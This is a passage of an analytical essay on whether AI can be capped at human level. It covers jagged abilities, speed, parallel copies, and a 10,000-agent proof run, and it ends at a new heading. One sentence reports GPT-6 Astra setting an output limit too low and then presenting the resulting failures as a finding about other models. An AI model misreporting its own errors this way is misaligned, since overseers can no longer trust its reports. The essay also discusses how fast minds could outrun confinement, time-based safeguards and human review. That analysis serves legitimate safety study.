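General AI systems in late 2026 have very uneven abilities. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure this "jaggedness". For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

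Researchers compare models with groups of people because no single person is equally good at everything. On a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, was therefore 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, a z-score of −1.02. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47. Its abilities were more even only because the weaker one improved more than the stronger one. A perfectly even model could still be superhuman at everything, so a cap would have to keep every z-score below a chosen limit.

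Tests of real work show the same unevenness in newer models. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators then judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best of these systems still falls short of the professional on more than half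 the projects.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried to automate itself by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, which would not have been acceptable from a person. Models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models. The score excludes a basic chart-making task, which the researchers had already dropped because Fable 5.1 usually got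 it right at the first attempt.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a second round of tests in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Even a single small organization therefore has more than one level of human competence.

An average score can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These points are not human percentiles and the gaps are small, but a limit on the overall index would not have limited either skill. Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual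 tasks people do with a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

A developer who wants to stop at human level has to decide which skill determines when to stop. If development ends when the first skill passes the best humans, mathematics would have ended it while AI was still failing most freelance projects. Choosing experiments might have done so too, since Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) found Claude Opus 5.5 more efficient at it than human experts. If development continues until the last skill reaches human level, many others will be far beyond it by then. General models have not passed through a stage where all their skills were close to human level, so developers cannot get human-bounded AI just by stopping early. They would have to hold back the strong skills while the weak ones catch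 up. Maia succeeded at this in one board game, which is far short of doing it for every profession.

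## Human-level thought run faster

Developers who managed to cap every skill at the human level could still run the system on faster hardware. A mind's speed is the number of hours of subjective time it goes through in one hour of outside time. An hour of subjective time is as much thinking as a person does in an hour, whether or not the system experiences anything. A person has a speed of 1, and a system that does a 40-hour week of thinking in one hour has a speed of 40.

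Throughput is the total work all copies do. If n copies each run at speed s, they do n × s hours of thinking per outside hour. One copy at speed 10 and ten copies at speed 1 have the same throughput, but they may finish a job at very different times. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group also has to divide the task and spend time communicating. The post suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

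A system can also have high throughput but be very slow. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called fast human-equivalent thought "weak superhumanity". Vinge gave the example of a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly, and used it to argue that nobody could confine such a mind. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from human thought in more than speed, and Vinge doubted that a dog's mind could reach human insight by running faster. Vinge thought many speculations about superintelligence described only the weak kind. A single copy of a human-bounded AI could be superhuman only in this weak sense, by thinking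 faster.

Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would be about 57,000 years of thinking. In the same essay, he warned that a mind of fixed capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which at that speed would take a day or two. If this is right, a ceiling on competence also limits how much useful thinking one mind can do, however fast it runs. Operators could restart the system from an earlier saved state, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

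*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of a simulated brain that runs at 10,000 times human speed and would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Arithmetic supports these figures. Book Reading Time estimates that an average reader, at 250 words a minute, would need 5 hours and 45 minutes to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. At 10,000 times that speed, it would take about two seconds. A five-hour afternoon would give the simulated brain the equivalent of 5.7 years.

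The outside world would seem almost still to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a friend dropping a teacup and the fast mind watching it sink towards the carpet for several hours. Several hours is a slight exaggeration, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter of subjective time. The mind would still have time to order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers before the cup landed. But if the replacement took a day to arrive, the wait would feel like 27 years.

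### What sets the speed of a language model

Arguments for speeds this high often start from hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches to replace one firing, it would still be about 10,000 times faster than a brain by this comparison. Today's language models fall far short of that speed because they spend much of their time moving data.

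A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. It normally produces them one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what this means for speed and cost. In the simplest case, with one chip and short texts, the time per token is whichever of these is longer:

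- the size of the parameters divided by the rate at which the chip reads memory
- the amount of arithmetic divided by the rate at which the chip does arithmetic

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters for each token. No user of that chip can get more than about 47 tokens a second by this method.

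However, once the chip has read a parameter, it can use that parameter for many requests. In this example, about 300 requests can share each reading before the arithmetic becomes the slower step, so the operator gets about 300 times as much text from the same chip without slowing anyone down. Bulk processing is therefore cheap, while a provider that serves only a few users at once, to give them faster replies, pays more per token.

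An operator can speed up the model by dividing it among several chips, so that each reads only its own part. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer of the network, which takes longer as their number grows. Erdil found that beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, the top speed was 189 tokens a second on 24 chips. The best balance of speed and price was 107 tokens a second on seven chips.

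Those figures already include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that pass a statistical test. The text has the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimated that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model, at a similar cost per token. Each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by only about 25% at a fixed cost per token, so doubling it would take about three generations.

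Different hardware can run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would generate up to 750 tokens a second on systems from Cerebras, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras makes very large chips that keep memory next to the processors, which shortens the slow step in Erdil's model. Smaller speedups are already on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token.

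### Longer reasoning uses up the gain

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so developers can use extra speed for longer thinking instead of quicker answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists speeds of 45 to 49 tokens a second at all five of the model's effort settings. At the lowest setting, the model takes 3.1 minutes per task and scores 43 on the firm's intelligence index. At the highest, it takes 19.2 minutes and scores 57. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest roughly doubles the time, from 9.4 minutes, and adds two points.

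In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs K2-V2*, moving Claude Fable 5.1 from its second-highest to its highest setting lengthened the wait for the first tokens from 76 to 252 seconds, while its score fell from 50 to 49. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on an earlier version of the index, the highest setting used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest. A model that generated text 11 times faster would therefore take as long at its highest setting as the current model takes at its lowest.

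A system can also become faster at a task without generating tokens any faster. In a simulation by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per computer-use task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. Time to finish a task is closer to a measure of subjective thinking speed than tokens per second is, because a model that reaches the same result with half the words has, for practical purposes, thought twice as fast.

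### How fast 2026 models are compared with people

The table converts generation speeds into words at three-quarters of a word per token. The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The human rates are round numbers for ordinary English text.

| Who or what | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast typist | 2.7 | 120 | 0.5 |
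| Person reading | 5.6 | 250 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 2,100 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,800 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 135 |

A model's speed advantage over people depends on which human activity it is compared with. GPT-6 Astra writes about eight times as fast as a person reads and 18 times as fast as a good typist types. But people compose much more slowly than they type. An author who finishes 1,000 words in an eight-hour day averages two words a minute, which GPT-6 Astra exceeds by a factor of about 1,000.

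Measuring output in bits instead of words still leaves it uncertain how much faster AI is than people. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses. A typist at 120 words a minute hits about ten keys a second, and ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, which gives 10 bits a second. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra produces nearly 190 bits a second, or 19 times as much. However, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of 39 bits a second for human speech, which would cut the ratio to about five. It also reports an objection that the 10-bit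 limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement.

A more basic difficulty is that tokens are not units of thought. A model may need several hundred words to work out a threat that a chess player sees at a glance, yet recall in one line a theorem that would take the player a week to find. The best test is to time a person and a system on the same task and require the same quality from both. If an expert needed three hours for a task that GPT-6 Astra did equally well in 19 minutes, the model would be about nine times as fast on that task. It could easily be 100 times as fast on another task and slower than the expert on a third.

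How long a model takes on a task depends on what the timing includes. Artificial Analysis' comparison page *モデル比較* defines time per task as output tokens divided by output speed, which leaves out the time a model spends waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply.

### Waiting limits what speed can do

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that faster processing helps only with the part of a job that can use it. The rest takes as long as before and soon dominates the total. Let w be the fraction of a project's original time that goes on waiting for experiments or people, and s the speed of the thinker. Then

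overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a project takes a person 100 weeks, ten of them spent waiting, a thinker 50 times as fast does the other 90 weeks' work in 1.8 weeks but still waits ten. The project then takes 11.8 weeks, which is about 8.5 times as fast. If only one of the 100 weeks is spent waiting, the project takes just under three weeks, which is about 34 times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up at speed 10 | Speed-up at speed 50 | Speed-up at speed 1,000 | Limit at any speed |
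|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If a person doing a task spends a tenth of the time waiting, an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would not finish much sooner than one that thinks 50 times as fast. Shortening the waits would then help more than speeding up the thinking.

Mathematical proof is close to the top of the table, because a mathematician needs little from the outside world except a way to check the result. Much software is also near the top, although programmers have to wait for tests to run and for users to report problems. Drug trials are near the bottom. If doctors need to know whether patients are alive after five years, the trial takes five years, and faster thinking can only help with the design and analysis. Diplomacy is also near the bottom, because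 a negotiator who drafts a treaty in a minute still has to wait while the other government consults its ministers and its parliament votes.

When thinking gets faster, people rearrange their work to wait less, which Amdahl's formula doesn't account for. They can plan the next experiment while the current one runs, or replace some experiments with simulations. OpenAI's staff often start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI expected them to fit several rounds into a working day. The company still left judgment and deployment to engineers when its own systems needed urgent repairs, so part of that work continued at human speed.

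The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated how far such rearrangement can go in their conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan argued that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes. Cotra asked whether systems might instead learn most of what they need from games, code and simulations. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against a speed limit, as would truly convincing simulations.

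Cotra also noted that regulation and people's preferences do not slow harmful uses the way they slow helpful ones. A criminal with the same fast system does not have to wait for an ethics committee, as a hospital does. So w depends on the user as well as the task, and honest users may gain the least from speed.

Supervision also adds waiting. Suppose a person needs six minutes to check a page that takes a human author an hour to write. If the person checks every page, even an infinitely fast AI can produce checked pages only ten times as fast as a human author working unchecked. An AI that writes 50 times as fast as a human would produce them about eight times as fast. That would still be a large gain for a company such as Conjecture, which wanted to keep a person in the loop, but it is far below the thousandfold speeds that critics of its plan had in mind.

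### Two readings of the bound

People disagree about whether a human-level mind running at 50 times human speed is still human-bounded. Some apply the bound to which problems a system can solve. They count the fast mind as human-bounded because a person could solve the same problems given more time. Others apply the bound to what a system can do by a deadline. They say the fast mind exceeds it, because it can finish in about a week a job that would take a person a year.

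Conjecture's proposal fits the first reading better, since it was about reproducing the steps of human reasoning. Bostrom's terms fit the second, because he calls a fast enough human-level mind a superintelligence. The two readings are hard to keep apart, as chess shows. In a three-minute game, a club player running at 100 times normal speed has five hours to think. The player would win many more games and earn a higher rating without learning anything new about chess, and so would exceed a ceiling based on ratings but stay within one based on chess knowledge.

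The first reading also needs a time limit, because "a person could have solved it" means little if the person would need 10,000 years. A natural choice is a working lifetime of 80,000 hours, or 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. A system running day and night at 50 times human speed would do that much thinking in 67 days, and one at 10,000 times human speed would do it in eight hours. After that, it would have spent longer on a single problem than almost anyone ever has. Problems pass from one generation to the next, so a defender of this reading could allow several lifetimes, but the ceiling would then be what a whole research tradition could do.

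The right reading depends on what people want the bound to protect them from. The first is enough if the danger is a plan too clever for anyone to understand, since a person with time to study the plan could follow it. The second is needed if the danger is that a system acts before anyone can respond. Many ordinary safeguards depend on harm taking time. In the United States, a safe with a TL-30 rating has withstood experts with tools for 30 minutes, and its owner expects it to hold until the police arrive. Monthly audits similarly rely on an embezzler being unable to do too much damage in a month.

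Speed weakens premise 2 of the dilemma, that a capped system on a small scale adds little that hiring people would not, because no employer can hire someone who does a year's work in a week. But this argument depends on what the system can do by a deadline. A defender who then calls the system safe because a person could eventually solve the same problems is using a different reading of "human-level". That switch is legitimate only if the system can think fast while its effects on the world stay slow. For example, software engineers could have a fast system rewrite a power grid's control code in a week, then spend three months reviewing the code before installing it. Such a delay isn't possible when the system is needed to respond to an attack in progress.

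## Many copies working at once

A developer can run many copies of an AI system at ordinary speed instead of running one copy very fast. Training a second surgeon takes years, but a trained AI model is a file, so anyone with the file and enough chips can start another copy with the same skills in minutes.

### The labor supply of a copied worker

Let n be the number of copies, s their speed relative to a person, and h the hours each copy works in a year. If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, the copies supply

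L = n × s × h / 2,000

person-year equivalents each year. A copy that runs day and night works 8,760 hours, so even at human speed it supplies about 4.4 person-years. The million person-years from a thousand copies at 1,000 times human speed become 4.4 million if the copies never stop.

Some published speeds already account for AI working nights and weekends. "Fifty times as fast as a researcher" can mean 50 hours of thinking per hour or 50 years of work per calendar year. In the second case, multiplying by 4.4 counts the nights and weekends twice. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future model whose training hardware could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would supply 44 million person-years of work a year if that speed refers only to thinking, but 10 million if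 it already includes the extra hours.

Operators can't choose the number of copies (n) and their speed (s) independently, because all the copies share one stock of chips. In Erdil's cost model, faster replies cost more per token, so doubling every copy's speed usually cuts the number of copies by more than half.

### How many copies the hardware can run

Developers need a huge number of chips to train a model, and can then use the same chips to run it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, while generating a token takes about two. The arithmetic used to train a model is therefore enough to generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same arithmetic would generate about 45 trillion.

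Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At 250 working days a year, 45 trillion tokens would equal 750,000 person-years of thinking. In practice the number would be lower, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model. Llama 3 could not do most people's jobs, but the ratio would be similar for a better model.

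Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He used Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the computing power needed to train a human-level AI, and assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036. Whoever trained it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. *Counting AGIs* collects other early figures, including researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of 30 million copies of GPT-6 and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate of perhaps 100 million human equivalents.

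Epoch AI instead counted the work that existing hardware could do. It estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, which would be the output of 80 million workers at 240,000 tokens per person per day. But a GPT-5 token may do less work than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of the brain's, gives about 100,000.

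Each of these digital workers represents one person's eight-hour day of work, so the count already accounts for models running around the clock. The count covers one company in late 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most AI computing power is probably outside the leading laboratories. More importantly, it covers only tasks models could already do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, separates the number of digital workers on automated tasks, which is all a copy count measures, from the share of tasks that AI can automate.

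Seven million workers would be hundreds of times as many as the roughly 10,000 people employed at frontier AI companies, but well under 1% of the world's workforce. So if the models were good enough, existing hardware could already supply a very large research staff, but not a workforce comparable in size to the world's.

### Why a million copies are not a million times one

Some work has to be done in order, and adding copies doesn't speed it up. Nobody can test a program before it is written, for example. Amdahl's formula applies again, with w now the share of the work that copies cannot divide among themselves. A faster copy would still finish that share sooner.

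Copies also have to tell each other what they are doing. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. Organizations avoid most of these conversations by appointing managers, but managing also takes time, and managers lose information when they summarize. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this overhead in small teams of AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions towards a goal. The total number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens on software projects in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams.

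A third problem is that identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if all 101 reason identically, the majority is right only 60% of the time. If the errors are partly correlated, with a correlation of ρ between any two copies, averaging n copies' estimates is only as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, averaging a million copies' estimates is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. Different instructions or source material can lower the correlation, but copies of one model still share any errors it learned in training.

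Economic models often combine these losses into one number, the parallelization penalty. In these models, output is proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of copies and λ is less than 1. The table shows a group's modeled output as a multiple of one copy's output.

| λ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 40 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 630 | 16,000 |
| 1 (no penalty) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

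In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at Microsoft that gives a rough value for λ. They asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access, and scored the results by the share of tests passed. The agents claimed tasks without a central manager, shared their findings, and merged their code into a common version. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, eight agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by 60 minutes, and 128 agents by 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is coarse because progress was checked only every half hour.

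Larger groups also produced better programs, though the gains were small relative to the extra computing. Across the five hardest programs in the benchmark, increasing the number of agents from one to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19% to 29%. On pandoc, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 agents passed 55%.

Experiments need hardware as well as workers. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a fixed team of agents completed experiments only 2.18 times as fast with four graphics processors as with one, which is equivalent to speed growing with the number of processors raised to the power of 0.56. When team size varied, the largest team never performed best.

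A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted important advances on four lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. If crowding explained the whole decline, λ would be near zero. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, said each experiment in the field had to be far more complicated than the one before. Because discoveries became harder as the number of scientists grew, we can't tell from these counts how much of the decline came from crowding.

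A low λ makes the dilemma worse for human-bounded AI. To speed up a field tenfold only by adding workers, an operator needs about 27 times the original workforce if λ is 0.7, but 316 times if it is 0.4. This raises R, the amount of labor at which the system becomes strategically relevant, without raising S, the amount at which the safety bound fails.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Copies can avoid the overhead of communicating by each working alone on the same problem, but somebody then has to pick the best answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 independent attempts and 99% with 500.

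Repeated attempts bring much poorer returns over a whole set of problems than on a single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern, which Brown and colleagues found in 2024 when they let language models try mathematical problems many times. Each problem is solved quickly if it is solved at all, but the set includes some problems on which the chance of success per attempt is tiny. Once the easy problems are solved, further attempts go mostly to problems that the models almost never solve. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows mathematically that if p is the chance of success per attempt, and the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1), the unsolved share after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α). With an α of 0.3, cutting the unsolved share to a half takes about 10 times as many attempts, and cutting it to a quarter takes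 about 100 times as many.

The gains in quality also shrink as the number of attempts grows. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it, so 10,000 times as many attempts yield slightly less than twice the improvement.

Having many copies attempt the same problem and keeping the best answer is compatible with a human-level cap, because one copy produced that answer alone and a person could have produced it on an exceptionally good day. But the method needs a reliable way to recognize the best answer. A proof checker or a speed test can sort a million attempts overnight, but a committee could not read a million plans for AI governance.

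### When a team beats a single agent

Many studies report that a team of agents outperforms one agent, but they often compare the team with a single quick answer, so the team may win only because it used more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. Teams had beaten a single quick answer in 123 of the comparisons that could also be made against repeated sampling, and in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents who debated reached 71.5%. A simple vote among the five agents' answers before the debate reached 74.7%.

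In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that required combining several facts, giving each the same number of thinking tokens. Except at the smallest budget, which was too short for useful reasoning, a single agent did as well as the teams or better. The reason is a standard result in information theory. If an agent writes a message M from all the information it has, C, then M cannot contain more information about the correct answer than C does, so a single agent that uses all of C gains nothing from also reading M. But real models use long texts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent has more material than it can handle.

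A team of agents does not always outperform a single agent, even with more computing. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a checker had two to three times the computing of a single agent and got exactly the same score.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the type of task. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The most robust finding was that teams added little once a single agent could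 do about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues used 2025 models and at most nine agents, so this threshold may not hold for larger groups of stronger models.

The best recent results for teams come from long tasks with automatic scoring. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which ranged from formal proofs to fast code for graphics chips. They compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten teams of ten, whose members posted notes on a common forum. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%.

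Communication itself helped here. On one task, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because agents that debate a question start with the same evidence, whereas agents that spend hours running experiments learn different things they can share. Ten isolated teams of ten, the most productive arrangement for this kind of task, also look less dangerous than a community of 100. They are easier to oversee because a bad idea in one team cannot spread to the other nine.

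### Short-lived copies and long educations

A worker that lasts only a day may be a poor substitute for one that spends years learning a subject. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about this in writing. Christiano had proposed training an AI to imitate a person working for a short time, having many copies divide a hard question among themselves, and then training a new model to imitate the whole group. The working time had to be short because developers would need many examples of people doing the work, and month-long examples would be too expensive.

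Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies that each run for one day, starting with only arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the end. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. The first copies could leave notes, but a later copy that needs more than a day to understand calculus would stop running before it could use them. Yudkowsky allowed that the copies might carry out a cleverer program step by step without understanding it, like clerks who follow rules for answering letters in a language they cannot read. The group as a whole would then understand something that none of its members understood, and their good intentions would not constrain it.

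Christiano replied that people, even those with little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. He thought the dispute was about how far thinking can be divided into pieces, and wanted to settle it by experiment. He expected systems of many copies to manage tasks that looked to him harder than Yudkowsky's example. He also denied assuming that a group of well-meaning parts must itself be well-meaning. He planned to combine the copies without introducing the particular pressures that make a system pursue bad goals, and accepted that the plan would fail if those pressures arose anyway.

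Human science is a partial precedent for Christiano's view. Calculus took generations to work out, and students now learn it from notes in a few months, but that is still much longer than the one day each copy would get. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, so his objection is to the one-day limit, not to copying itself.

Later experiments partly support each of them. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a fresh agent. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with a known solution, so the agents had to follow a method reliably but not invent one.

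Running longer does not by itself help current models much. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that splitting a fixed budget among several short sessions can beat one long session. Agents in one long run kept declaring their solution optimal and waiting, even when told to continue. On one task, Wang and colleagues found that a single agent scored 52.0 points with six hours and 52.7 with 12, while two agents working together for six hours gained 5.4 points. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), the progress of four agents levelled off even when they communicated. On one task, a team that periodically cleared its memory finished 15% ahead of agents working separately.

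None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because years of study change what a person finds easy, while a long session mostly gives a model more text to reread. Today's models also start with calculus and nearly everything else in the textbooks, so the argument now concerns ideas that nobody has written down yet. Much of the objection would not apply to copies that merged what they learned instead of leaving notes.

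### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest published test of many AI copies doing research together is the run described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, and OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their solution, a vortex under a smooth external force spirals inward until its speed becomes infinite in finite time.

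OpenAI divided the agents into groups, told some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they do not, and let agents talk within their group. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used its Codex tool to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

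Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. That output is equivalent to about 2,200 person-years by Epoch AI's figure for human thought, or 65 to 650 by its figures for GPT-5 on software tasks. The developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

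The run shows that a developer can keep thousands of agents working on a famous problem for days and get a correct answer in less than a week. It also bears on Yudkowsky's objection, since the agents produced new mathematics while exchanging messages, but they began with far more knowledge than the copies he imagined. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof relied heavily on a strategy Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, so one of the main ideas came from people.

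The run is weak evidence about human-bounded AI because OpenAI used an unreleased model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, with no cap on its mathematical ability, and replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. Nobody knows whether 10,000 copies of a capped mathematician would have found the proof. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their use of its models. OpenAI denies seeing their work but cannot rule out that anonymized data from it helped improve the models.

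OpenAI also published no comparison with a smaller group on the same problem, so we can't estimate λ from the run. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as many hours of work as one agent running continuously for 100 years, which is how long a single agent would have needed if λ were 1. If λ were 0.4, as in the pandoc experiment, one agent could have finished in about five months, so adding the other 9,999 would have saved less than five months.

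## Copies that share what they learn

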